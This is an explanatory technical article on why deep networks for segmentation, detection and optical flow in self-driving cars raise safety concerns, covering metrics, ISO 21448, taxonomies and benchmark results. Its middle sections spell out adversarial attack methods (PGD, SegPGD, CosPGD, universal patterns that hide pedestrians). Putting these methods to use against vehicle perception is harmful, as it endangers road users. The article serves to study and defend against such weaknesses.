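# Properties of deep neural networks that raise safety concerns in dense-prediction perception for driving

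## What a car's perception network produces and how its errors become hazards

Self-driving cars, and many cars that only assist a driver, rely on deep neural networks to interpret camera images. A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often millions. Engineers run the function on example images, compare its output with the correct answers, and adjust the values until the two agree well enough. They do not write rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Many perception networks in driving perform dense prediction, which means they produce outputs across the whole image, such as a class or motion vector for each pixel, or boxes at many locations.

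Dense-prediction networks have properties that make their safety hard to demonstrate. A small change in the image can alter many predictions at once. A wrong prediction can have a high confidence score. Engineers cannot read the internal computation, and training produces behaviour that nobody specified. The danger depends on what the network passes to the rest of the car and on what else has to go wrong before a mislabelled pixel leads to a collision.

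### Three outputs from one street scene

Suppose a car approaches a junction in a town. A stop sign stands at the corner, a pedestrian waits between two parked cars and a cyclist crosses from the left. The front camera takes a 2048 × 1024 pixel image with red, green and blue values for each pixel, so the network receives about 6.3 million numbers.

A semantic segmentation network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, person or car, whereas an image classifier gives one label to the whole picture. For each pixel, the network computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. An image with *n* pixels and *k* values per pixel goes in as *n* × *k* numbers, and with *c* classes the output has *n* × *c* scores. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) introduced the Cityscapes benchmark, which has images of 2048 × 1024 pixels and evaluates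 networks on 19 classes. A network with those classes produces 2048 × 1024 × 19 scores per image, or about 39.8 million. The planning software, which chooses the car's path, can use the finished map to find where the road ends and the pavement begins.

Object detection produces a list instead of a map. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* describes each entry as a box around an object, a category and a confidence score. The network typically computes candidate boxes across the image, and a filtering step called non-maximum suppression then deletes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one. A correct list for the junction has five entries: the sign, the pedestrian, the cyclist and the two parked cars. A tracker links these entries from frame to frame, a fusion component may combine them with radar or lidar measurements, and a function such as automatic emergency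 braking acts on the result.

Optical flow needs two consecutive frames. *Freespace Optical Flow Modeling for Automated Driving* (2023) distinguishes an older definition, based on how image brightness changes over time, from the one used in datasets for neural networks, which is the displacement of corresponding pixels between adjacent frames. The output is one horizontal and one vertical number per pixel, about 4.2 million numbers in all. Because the car is moving, nearly every pixel shifts. The road surface and the parked cars shift in a pattern that follows from the car's own motion, but the cyclist's pixels do not fit that pattern. Later software can use the mismatch to find moving road users, including some that the detector has no class for.

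In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and two fellow engineers at Bosch analyse only dense tasks like these, not image classification. They point out that there are too many possible functions from such an input to such an output to analyse exhaustively. If each of the 6.3 million input values can take 256 levels, the number of possible images alone has more than 15 million digits, so any test set is a vanishingly small sample of them.

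### How training sets the output

A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before it by weights (the adjustable values), adds up the products and passes each sum through an activation function. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Without such a non-linear step, the layers together would reduce to one weighted sum. Many image networks use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. The area of the image that a value depends on, called its receptive field, covers a few neighbouring pixels in an early layer and is much larger in a deep layer.

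The last layer of a segmentation network gives each pixel one raw score $z_c$ per class. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from Bosch, describes the network's task as estimating the conditional probability of each class given the image. Training needs a dataset of images with correct labels and a loss function, which measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. If a pixel shows a person and the network gives "person" a value of 0.9, the loss at that pixel is about 0.11; at 0.1 it is about 2.3. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each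 weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images. Detectors add a term for the position of the box, and flow networks commonly use the distance between the predicted and the true vector.

Two consequences of this procedure matter for safety. First, gradient descent keeps any correlation that lowers the loss, whether or not it relates to what makes a pedestrian a pedestrian. Willers and colleagues stress that networks learn correlations in the data rather than semantic or causal relations. Second, a standard loss counts every pixel equally, so a pedestrian who fills 300 pixels of the junction image accounts for about one in seven thousand of the loss terms. Safety engineers define risk by combining how often an event happens with how severe it is, but the loss includes severity only if a developer adds it.

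Labels are a further limit. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Cityscapes has 5,000 images with high-quality pixel labels from 50 cities, all recorded by day in spring, summer or autumn, so a good result on it is no evidence of performance at night or in snow. The shortage is worse for optical flow, because nobody can mark by hand where each of two million pixels moved. In *Optical Flow for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Shen, Kerofsky and Yogamani studied the fisheye cameras that carmakers increasingly use for the area close to the car. They had only one fisheye dataset with true flow. They trained on synthetic images and reported that the network generalized well to real ones.

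### What the standard metrics measure

Researchers score segmentation by intersection over union (IoU). For one class, this is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the label assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. Suppose the pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels and the network marks 900 pixels as person, 800 of them correctly. The union is 1,100 pixels, so the IoU is 800/1,100, or about 0.73. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over classes.

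The usual metric for detection is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a true box exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold for accepting a box raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class as the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over classes.

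End-point error (EPE), the metric for optical flow, is the average length of the difference between two flow fields, usually the predicted and the true one:

$$\mathrm{EPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \hat{u}_i - u_i\rVert$$

Here $\hat{u}_i$ and $u_i$ are the two motion vectors at pixel *i*. A prediction that is off by 3 pixels horizontally and 4 vertically has an error of 5 pixels at that point.

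All three figures are averages, and none contains information about the driving task. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car at 30 km/h whose detector misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss will almost certainly not matter, yet the usual metrics penalise it as heavily as missing a person directly in front of the car. Here the metric makes the network look worse than it is, but it can also make a network look better, since a test set full of large, unobstructed objects hides failures on the difficult ones. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) shows with a simple example that a better IoU need not mean better collision avoidance. Suppose one box covers 90 per cent of a pedestrian and nothing else, giving an IoU of 0.9, while another covers the whole pedestrian but is 30 per cent too large, giving an IoU of only 0.77. If the part missing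 from the first box is the side nearest the car, the second box is safer for the planner to use despite its lower IoU.

### From a missed stop sign to a car that does not stop

Automotive safety engineering developed around faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A network that fails to detect a stop sign while its hardware and code work as designed has no fault in this sense. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

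In the standard's cause-and-effect model, a functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit in what a component can do. It stays latent until a specific circumstance of the scene, called a triggering condition, activates it. The component then produces a wrong or missing output, called an output insufficiency, which alone or together with others contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Abrecht and colleagues add an earlier cause, the safety concern, which they define as the underlying source of a functional insufficiency in the network.

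The developers might have trained the network without any pictures of a certain type of stop sign (the safety concern), so it cannot recognise that type reliably (the functional insufficiency). If such a sign stands at the junction (the triggering condition), the network could omit it from the list of detected objects (the output insufficiency), and the car could drive on (the hazardous behaviour).

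Abrecht and colleagues also describe a version of the example in which the type of sign is familiar, but the scene contains an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to mislead the network. The safety concern in this case is brittleness. The network still misses the stop sign and the hazard is the same, but the remedies are largely different. Extra photographs of rare signs do not help against the patch, which requires adversarial training or a second kind of sensor. This difference is the main argument for sorting problems by their source rather than by the wrong output they cause.

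The patch is also hard to place under ISO 21448, which leaves cybersecurity threats to another document. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) respond by running a hazard analysis and a threat analysis side by side, on the grounds that the same sensitivity to small perturbations that causes accidental failures also makes attacks possible.

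A wrong output does not always create a hazard. If the network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops. ISO distinguishes insufficiencies that lead directly to hazardous behaviour from those that do so only when combined with insufficiencies elsewhere, for instance when a second sensor also misses the object. False detections can be as dangerous as missed objects. The standard gives the example of an emergency-braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway.

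### Which problems belong to the network itself

Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen safety concerns in four categories. Four of the fourteen are characteristics of the network.

Brittleness means that a network's prediction can change greatly when its input changes but the meaning of the scene does not. The input change may come from fog, sensor noise, a deliberate attack or just the move from one video frame to the next.

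"Uncertainty quantification challenges" refers to the difficulty of getting a network to indicate when its output is unreliable. Softmax values always sum to one over a fixed list of classes, so an object outside the list still receives a class. Many datasets do not contain electric scooter riders, so a network trained on them would generally classify these riders as pedestrians.

Deep neural networks are hard to understand for two reasons. They learn their own features instead of using hand-designed ones, and the learned features are mostly counterintuitive to people. They also have so many neurons and non-linear steps that it is hard to trace how those features lead to an output. Evaluators therefore rely largely on statistical tests that treat the network as a black box.

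The last of the four, idiosyncrasies of the model building process, covers side effects of design choices about training data, loss function and architecture. Cross-entropy loss, for example, does not distinguish between labelling a person as road and labelling a bus as a truck, though the first mistake is far more dangerous.

The other ten concerns lie outside the network. Three come from the open world: nobody can fully specify the operational design domain (the conditions under which the system is meant to drive), no dataset covers it, and it changes over time. Four concern data preparation: leakage between training and test sets, poor labels, biases, and a mismatch between the recorded data and what the car encounters in use. The last three concern evaluation: misalignment between intended, specified and actual behaviour, metrics that ignore safety, and unknown predictions for rare cases.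 The open-world and evaluation concerns apply to any component of an automated car, while the data and network concerns arise from deep learning. The categories can overlap. For example, a network may miss a snow-covered stop sign because its training set had no snow or because the network is brittle, and an engineer cannot tell which from the output alone.

Other groups have divided the same problems differently. The 2020 list by Willers and colleagues had nine concerns. The 2024 version kept six of them, split or widened the other three, and added model building and misalignment. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020), from the supplier Valeo and from Volkswagen, names five insufficiencies, each the lack of a desirable property. *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (Schwalbe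 and colleagues, 2020) names four. The table shows roughly how the entries correspond.

| Abrecht and colleagues | Willers and colleagues | Sämann and colleagues | Schwalbe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittleness | Brittleness | Lack of robustness | Instability |
| Incomprehensibility | Incomprehensible behaviour | Lack of explainability | Black-box nature |
| Uncertainty quantification challenges | Unreliable confidence information | Part of lack of plausibility | No separate entry |
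| Idiosyncrasies of model building | No entry | Counted as a cause, not an insufficiency | No separate entry |
| Seven concerns about the open world and data | Four concerns about data | Lack of generalization | Simple performance issues |
| No separate entry | No entry | Lack of plausibility | Incorrect internal logic (nearest match) |
| Latency, as a matter for evaluation | No entry | Lack of efficiency | Left out |

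The lists differ most on plausibility and efficiency. Sämann and colleagues call an output implausible when it contradicts physics or common sense, such as a pedestrian of impossible size or in a place where no pedestrian could stand. Schwalbe and colleagues look for the defect inside the network. Their example, as reprinted in Schwalbe's dissertation, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), is a network that predicts a pedestrian below every traffic light because the two appeared together in its training data. Such a prediction can look plausible, so a check on sizes and positions would not catch it.

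Efficiency covers computing time and memory, not correctness. A correct detection still fails to protect a pedestrian if it arrives too late for the car to brake. Abrecht and colleagues agree that late predictions can do the same damage as false ones, but they treat latency as another property to measure on the target hardware rather than as a source of insufficiency in its own right.

Pavlitska and colleagues, who used Sämann's list of five in their own risk analysis, note that the field still has no common taxonomy. Brittleness and incomprehensibility appear in all four lists, under various names. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the lists were independent, because they share authors. Sämann and Shervin Raafatnia of Bosch are among Schwalbe's co-authors, and Raafatnia also worked on both Bosch papers.

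## Why a small change in an image can change many predictions

Brittleness can be expressed as a ratio. Take an image $x$, add a change $\delta$, and divide the resulting change in the network's output by the size of the change in its input:

$$\frac{\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert}{\lVert \delta\rVert}$$

The Lipschitz ratio is the distance between two outputs divided by the distance between the inputs that produced them. If it never exceeds some number $L$, the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. A high ratio is sometimes necessary. An empty crossing and the same crossing with a child on it should produce different outputs, so the ratio has to be high somewhere between those two images. A network is brittle if the ratio is high around images that all show the same thing.

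The double bars stand for a norm, which is a measure of size, and researchers mostly use one of two. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input value. The l-2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. When colour values are scaled from 0 to 1, a common l-infinity limit, written ε, is 8/255, so each value may change by at most 8 of its 255 steps.

The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. Turning one black pixel white has an l-infinity size of 1, far over the limit ε, but an l-2 size of 1.7. Shifting every value of a 2048 × 1024 image by 8/255 stays within the limit, but its l-2 size is about 79. Neither norm measures whether the meaning of the scene has changed, so researchers keep ε small so that they can assume it has not.

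### How tiny changes add up

The standard derivation comes from three Google researchers, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Consider a score that is just a weighted sum of the inputs, $\sum_i w_i x_i$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes it by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed ε in size, the best choice for an attacker is to raise every input with a positive weight by ε and lower every input with a negative weight by ε. All the contributions then have the same sign:

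$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i w_i\delta_i = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, every weight has magnitude 0.01, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. The worst case shifts the score by 0.031 × 10,000 × 0.01, which is about 3.1. If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of 0.031 × 0.01 × √10,000, or about 0.03. The worst-case shift is about a hundred times this standard deviation, even though both perturbations change every input by the same magnitude.

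A shift of 3.1 in the score is enough to reverse a confident decision. If "person" and "road" are the only two classes and the score is the difference between their raw scores, this shift lowers the probability of "person" from 0.90 to 0.28. Adding random noise of the same size to the image typically changes that probability by no more than half a percentage point.

For *n* inputs of equal weight, the two cases differ by a factor of √*n*, so the difference grows with image size. The worst case grows in proportion to *n* only if the weights stay the same size as *n* increases. Developers usually start training with weights roughly proportional to 1/√*n*, and the worst case then grows in proportion to √*n*.

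Near a given image, a deep network behaves somewhat like a weighted sum, with the gradient of the loss as the weights. An attacker computes this gradient as in training, but for the pixel values instead of the network's weights, and changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method.

In a test on images of handwritten digits, the attack used a perturbation size ε of 0.25, which is large, although people can still read the digits. The error rate of a simple linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent. A deeper network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the attacked digits, and still misclassified 86.2 per cent after training on digits with random noise of the same size. Good results under random sensor noise are therefore weak evidence about the worst case.

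### What changes when the output covers the whole image

A segmentation network makes about two million predictions per Cityscapes image, one for each pixel, whereas an image classifier makes only one. An attacker who wants to disturb all of them must use a single perturbation, and the attacker's objective is the loss averaged over all pixels. Each input value lies in the receptive fields of many output pixels, so changing it changes all of their scores at once.

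This overlap can also hinder an attacker. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* that the gradients for different pixels may oppose each other, so the attacker cannot choose the best perturbation for each pixel separately. Attacks on segmentation networks need more computation than attacks on classifiers. One gradient step is too weak to fool a segmentation network effectively, as Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) report in *SegPGD*, but more steps overcome the difficulty.

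Object detectors apply hard cut-offs to the network's output. If the software accepts boxes with a score of at least 0.50 and a pedestrian scores 0.52, a perturbation that lowers the score by 0.03 removes the pedestrian from the list of detections. Non-maximum suppression can have a similar effect even when every score is high. If two overlapping candidate boxes score 0.80 and 0.79, a shift of 0.02 in one score can change which box is kept, and the reported position jumps. If their overlap falls from just above the suppression limit to just below it, both boxes are kept and the detector reports one pedestrian as two. At such a cut-off, the Lipschitz ratio of the complete detector has no upper limit, however smooth the network is. Abrecht and colleagues note that such sporadic detections are a problem for the tracker or fusion component that receives them.

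In optical flow, a small change in an image shifts the predicted vectors continuously, rather than changing class labels or removing bounding boxes. The size of the shift depends partly on how the network matches the two frames.

### Searching for the worst case

Nobody can try every perturbation within the limit, so researchers search for a bad one. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD):

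$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\big)$$

The search starts from the image plus random noise. Each step moves every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss $L$ for the correct labels $y$. The operation $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid colour range. Gu and colleagues used a step of 0.01 with ε at 8/255, so a value can reach the limit from its original setting in four steps, and the remaining steps refine the combination of changes.

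The attacker needs the network's weights but not necessarily the correct labels. Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021), in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, observe that no such labels exist for what a moving car is filming. They demonstrated an attack that uses the network's own predictions instead of labels and steers the output towards the class the network gives the lowest probability. The attack badly distorted the output of ICNet, a real-time segmentation network, on a Cityscapes street scene.

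PGD can prove that a damaging perturbation exists by finding one, but failing to find one proves little, because a better search might succeed. One segmentation network that Gu and colleagues had trained on attacked images might have seemed fairly robust after ten steps of PGD, when its mIoU was 28.79 per cent, but after a hundred steps its mIoU was only 3.95 per cent.

Plain PGD is inefficient in dense prediction because it gives more weight to pixels it has already flipped than to pixels that are still correct. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the correct class's raw score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of that class. A confidently correct pixel with $p$ at 0.9 therefore contributes 0.1, while a flipped pixel with $p$ at 0.01 contributes 0.99. As a result, the attack keeps lowering $p$ at pixels that are already wrong, which raises the loss but not the number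 of errors.

SegPGD, an attack by Gu and colleagues, separates correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones at every step and weights their losses by $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, where $\lambda = (t-1)/2T$ at step $t$ of $T$. The first step therefore uses only the correctly classified pixels, and the two groups approach equal weight as the steps continue. Keeping $\lambda$ at zero throughout works less well because misclassified pixels left out of the loss can become correct again.

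*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) replaced this division with a continuous weight, the cosine similarity between the network's probabilities at a pixel and the correct label. With three classes, a pixel with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the first being correct, gets a weight of about 1.0. At 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05, the prediction is narrowly wrong and the weight is still 0.67. At 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it is 0.12. Because the weight does not depend on a pixel being right or wrong, the method also works for optical flow, where an attacker can use it to push the vectors towards a chosen target. With zero motion as the target, an attack on RAFT, a widely used flow network, made the outline of a moving car blend into the background in one street scene.

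Measured robustness depends on the attack used and the number of steps it runs. For the same segmentation network and the same ε, a hundred steps reduced mIoU to 6.79 per cent with PGD, 2.69 per cent with SegPGD and almost zero with CosPGD. Under SegPGD, PSPNet appeared more robust than DeepLabV3 with three steps, but less robust with five or more. These figures describe the worst case within the limit ε and do not give the probability that ordinary driving produces such an input.

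### One pattern for every image

PGD computes a new perturbation for each image, which an attacker could hardly do for a camera on a moving car. In 2017, Metzen and colleagues looked for a single pattern that works on any street scene. They updated one shared pattern using the gradient averaged over up to 2,975 Cityscapes training images, then added it to validation images not used in the search. They also set the loss to zero for pixels that the network already assigned to the desired class with more than 75 per cent confidence, an early form of the reweighting in SegPGD.

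In one experiment, researchers altered images to make a network output a fixed segmentation of an unrelated street. They changed each colour value by at most 10 steps out of 255, which people notice only on close inspection. In the validation images, 91 per cent of the pixels took the label from the other street, so a car would have received nearly the same map whatever was in front of it.

Another experiment, closer to a realistic hazard, sought a pattern that would make the network give its normal output but with all pedestrians removed and the gaps filled from the surroundings. Because pedestrians cover so few pixels, a pattern optimised with an unweighted loss mostly preserved the background and hid only 41 per cent of pedestrian pixels. When nearly all the weight was on pedestrian pixels, the pattern hid 92 per cent of them and left 86 per cent of the background unchanged. The same pattern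 hid 84.5 per cent on CamVid, a different driving dataset.

These results are dated because they come from FCN-8s, an early segmentation network. The attacker also needed control over the digital image inside the car. When the fixed-street pattern was applied to another network, PSPNet, it still disrupted the predictions, cutting the IoU with the true labels from 75.8 to 8.8 per cent. But it no longer controlled the output, which matched the attacker's target with an IoU of only 9.5 per cent.

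### Competing explanations

Adversarial perturbations can exist because many small changes to an image can add up to a large change in a network's output. This does not explain why trained networks are so sensitive to them when people are not, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this sensitivity to near-linearity. Designers choose components such as ReLU because nearly linear networks are easy to train, but such networks are vulnerable to the sign-by-sign attack. This explanation is supported by the fact that a single gradient step often fools classifiers and that purely linear models have the same weakness. However, further steps make the attack much stronger, whereas they should add little if networks were close to linear along the attack direction.

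Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and they developed a way to find every linear piece along a straight line through the space of images. They found more non-linearity in the direction of the fast gradient sign attack than in a random direction. Networks trained with a method for provable robustness were much more linear, though one would expect them to be less linear if linearity were the weakness. The calculation with 10,000 inputs still explains why dimension matters, but excessive linearity is a poor explanation for the vulnerability of deep networks.

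Another explanation places the cause in the data. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019, as *Ignition Phase* (2025) summarises, that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that small changes can destroy and people often cannot perceive. Training keeps these patterns because they lower the loss. This is consistent with the universal perturbations, since networks trained on the same streets would learn some of the same fragile patterns. It is also consistent with the fixed-street pattern found by Metzen and colleagues, which contained faint edges laid out like the buildings and fences of the target scene.

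However, learned patterns cannot be the whole cause. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. This suggests that architecture and high dimension play a role, though the proof does not show that trained networks fail for the same reason. Architecture makes some difference in practice. Earlier work had found networks that process an image at several scales to be among the most robust, which is partly why Bär and colleagues chose ICNet, but their attack still succeeded.

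A newer account concerns how networks store what they learn. A layer with *d* values has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but a network may need to represent many more features than that. It can give them directions that are not quite perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. If feature *i* has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length one, then reading out feature *j* gives

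$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on normal images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many of them in a combination that no normal image contains.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks in which they could control this crowding of features. The perturbations found by the PGD attack closely matched those they had calculated from the interference, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The account also explains why attacks transfer between networks. Where correlations in the training data forced different networks into the same arrangement of features, 98 per cent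 of attacks transferred, compared with 5 per cent where the arrangements differed.

The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. When they reduced the last layer to two dimensions, the interference between classes predicted the structure of attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, where the network was far more accurate, the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability to attacks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest it may be the primary cause. In toy models, they found that changing superposition changes robustness and vice versa. In the standard image network ResNet18, they showed only that training for robustness changes superposition, which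 leaves the causal question open. Applying these results to driving requires further caution because a Cityscapes network has only 19 classes and usually many more channels than that before its last layer. Any substantial superposition would therefore probably have to occur among features in earlier layers, where Stevinson and colleagues have only preliminary results.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate the dimension of the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence, meaning the number of independent directions in which the set extends. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the space of possible images has 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20 directions, depending on the measure, but a standard network's set for that class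 extends in about 3,060. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every image, so a small change to any photograph of a dog can make the network classify it as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, though the most robust still had about 250 dimensions.

The correlation is clear, but part of it may come from the sampling method. To sample a set, the researchers start from random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions, and adjust it until the network is confident. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny adjustment is enough, so the samples remain almost pure noise and their measured dimension is high. The high dimension may therefore be partly a result of the fragility it is supposed to explain.

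No experiment so far singles out one cause. The exact measurements by Sotoudeh and Thakur count against simple linearity as the explanation, and the proof for random networks shows that the weakness can occur without fragile patterns in the data. Superposition has the best causal evidence, because the weakness disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues removed superposition, but they did this only in toy networks.

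### Can designers remove the weakness?

Neural networks are probably not inherently vulnerable to small changes in an image. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a large enough network can represent almost any function, including one whose output stays constant around each training image. Standard training does not require this. Human vision is further evidence that a robust solution exists, since people are not misled by the perturbations that cause networks to make errors.

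Finding that solution by training is much harder. After more than a decade of work, one of the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined still misclassified about 29 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images. They also cite a 2018 proof by Schmidt and colleagues that, in a simple statistical model, robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of input values. A Cityscapes image has 2,048 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. If the same rule held for street scenes, that factor would be about 45 times larger, and finely labelled street images are already scarce.

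## How far segmentation and object detection degrade under attack, weather and noise

A damaging perturbation exists for almost any street image, but a carmaker also needs to know how much accuracy a network loses and whether rain or a dirty lens can do similar harm. Researchers test attacks by searching for the most damaging change within a limit ε. They test corruptions, which are degradations that no adversary chose, by applying a fixed procedure that adds fog, blur or noise and recording how far the score falls.

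The early driving studies each covered one part of the problem. In 2018, Arnab and colleagues tested segmentation networks with attacks that Bär and colleagues describe as simple. In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues tested object detectors on Cityscapes and two other datasets with synthetic corruptions added. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2020) used almost 400,000 images and found that more accurate networks were usually more robust, but all the networks it tested were variants of one architecture, DeepLabv3+.

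### A benchmark of 137 models

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), from the University of Mannheim and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, reports 6,139 evaluations of 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. Each model combines an architecture with a backbone, the large part of the network that extracts features from the image. Developers usually train the backbone first on a large set of photographs such as ImageNet, then train the whole network for its task.

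| | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 76 | 61 |
| Evaluations | 2,052 | 4,087 |
| Datasets | Cityscapes, ADE20K, PASCAL VOC 2012, ACDC | MS-COCO, PASCAL VOC 2007 |
| Attacks | PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD | Fast gradient sign method, BIM (PGD without the random start), PGD |
| Corruptions | 15 | 25 |
| Reliability measure | Lowest mIoU under the three attacks, 20 steps each | Lowest mAP under BIM and PGD, 20 steps each |
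| Generalization measure | Lowest mIoU over 15 corruptions | Lowest mAP over 23 corruptions |

The 15 standard corruptions include sensor noise, several kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness and contrast, and JPEG compression. Each has five severity levels, and the researchers used the middle one because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong. Most of the ten extra corruptions for detectors depend on scene depth, so that fog, for example, thickens with distance. The generalization measure excludes two of the ten, which imitate video compression, because they needed too much computing time for some detectors.

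Both measures record the worst case because an average can hide a failure. A network that scores 60 per cent on fourteen corruptions and 5 per cent on fog averages 56 per cent, but its generalization measure is 5 per cent. The result depends on which corruptions are tested, and adding more can lower it but never raise it. The scores for segmentation and detection are therefore not comparable.

### Segmentation networks under attack

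Standard training gives no protection on Cityscapes at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran ten attacks on every image and kept the most damaging result. PSPNet's mIoU fell from 66.28 per cent to zero, and DeepLabv3's from 66.96 per cent to zero. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, CosPGD alone brought the scores of almost every Cityscapes model close to zero at the same limit, so the researchers could not use them to rank the models.

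*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) shows that attacks can succeed with a much smaller limit on the change to each pixel. A modern network trained on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes, had an mIoU of 77.2 per cent on clean images, 8.6 per cent under attack at a limit of 0.5/255 and 0.6 per cent at 1/255. A change of 1/255 is the smallest that an ordinary image file can store.

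The Mannheim researchers concluded that Mask2Former, a recent segmentation architecture that seemed to be an exception, is merely harder to attack. It scored slightly higher than other networks under 20 steps of PGD, but they could not run SegPGD or CosPGD on it because it does not provide a separate loss for each pixel. Under 40 steps of PGD with a limit of 2/255 on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes, its mIoU fell to 0.35 per cent, below the 3.8 per cent of a small SegFormer model. They also cite Mask2Former as evidence that size does not guarantee robustness, since it has far fewer parameters than the more vulnerable InternImage, but the ADE20K result weakens that argument.

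Some networks, notably SegFormer and InternImage with large backbones, kept part of their accuracy under l-2 attacks. The networks with the best clean accuracy also tended to be the most robust to these attacks. However, a limit on perturbation size in one norm has no exact equivalent in another, so the l-2 attacks may simply have been weaker.

### Blur, noise and synthetic weather

Corruptions such as weather and noise reduce accuracy less than attacks do, but the choice of network matters more under corruptions. In both segmentation and object detection, models with transformer backbones kept clearly more of their accuracy than most models with convolutional backbones. Transformer layers can combine information from distant parts of an image, not just neighbouring values as convolutional layers do.

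Transformer models also tend to be newer and larger, so the benchmark does not show that this difference in design is the cause. It also counts InternImage, the segmentation model most robust to corruptions, as a transformer, although it is built from a type of convolution. Among detectors, the convolutional backbone ConvNeXt-B did about as well as the transformers. Recent design and training may therefore matter as much as the type of layer.

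On Cityscapes, networks with more parameters did slightly better under most corruptions, but the relation was weak. Even InternImage lost a significant part of its accuracy.

Detectors' accuracy on clean images predicted their ranking well under corruption but not under attack. The backbone mattered more than the detection method. DDQ-DETR and DINO, two recent detectors, did relatively well under corruption with a large transformer backbone but very poorly with ResNet50, an older and smaller convolutional network.

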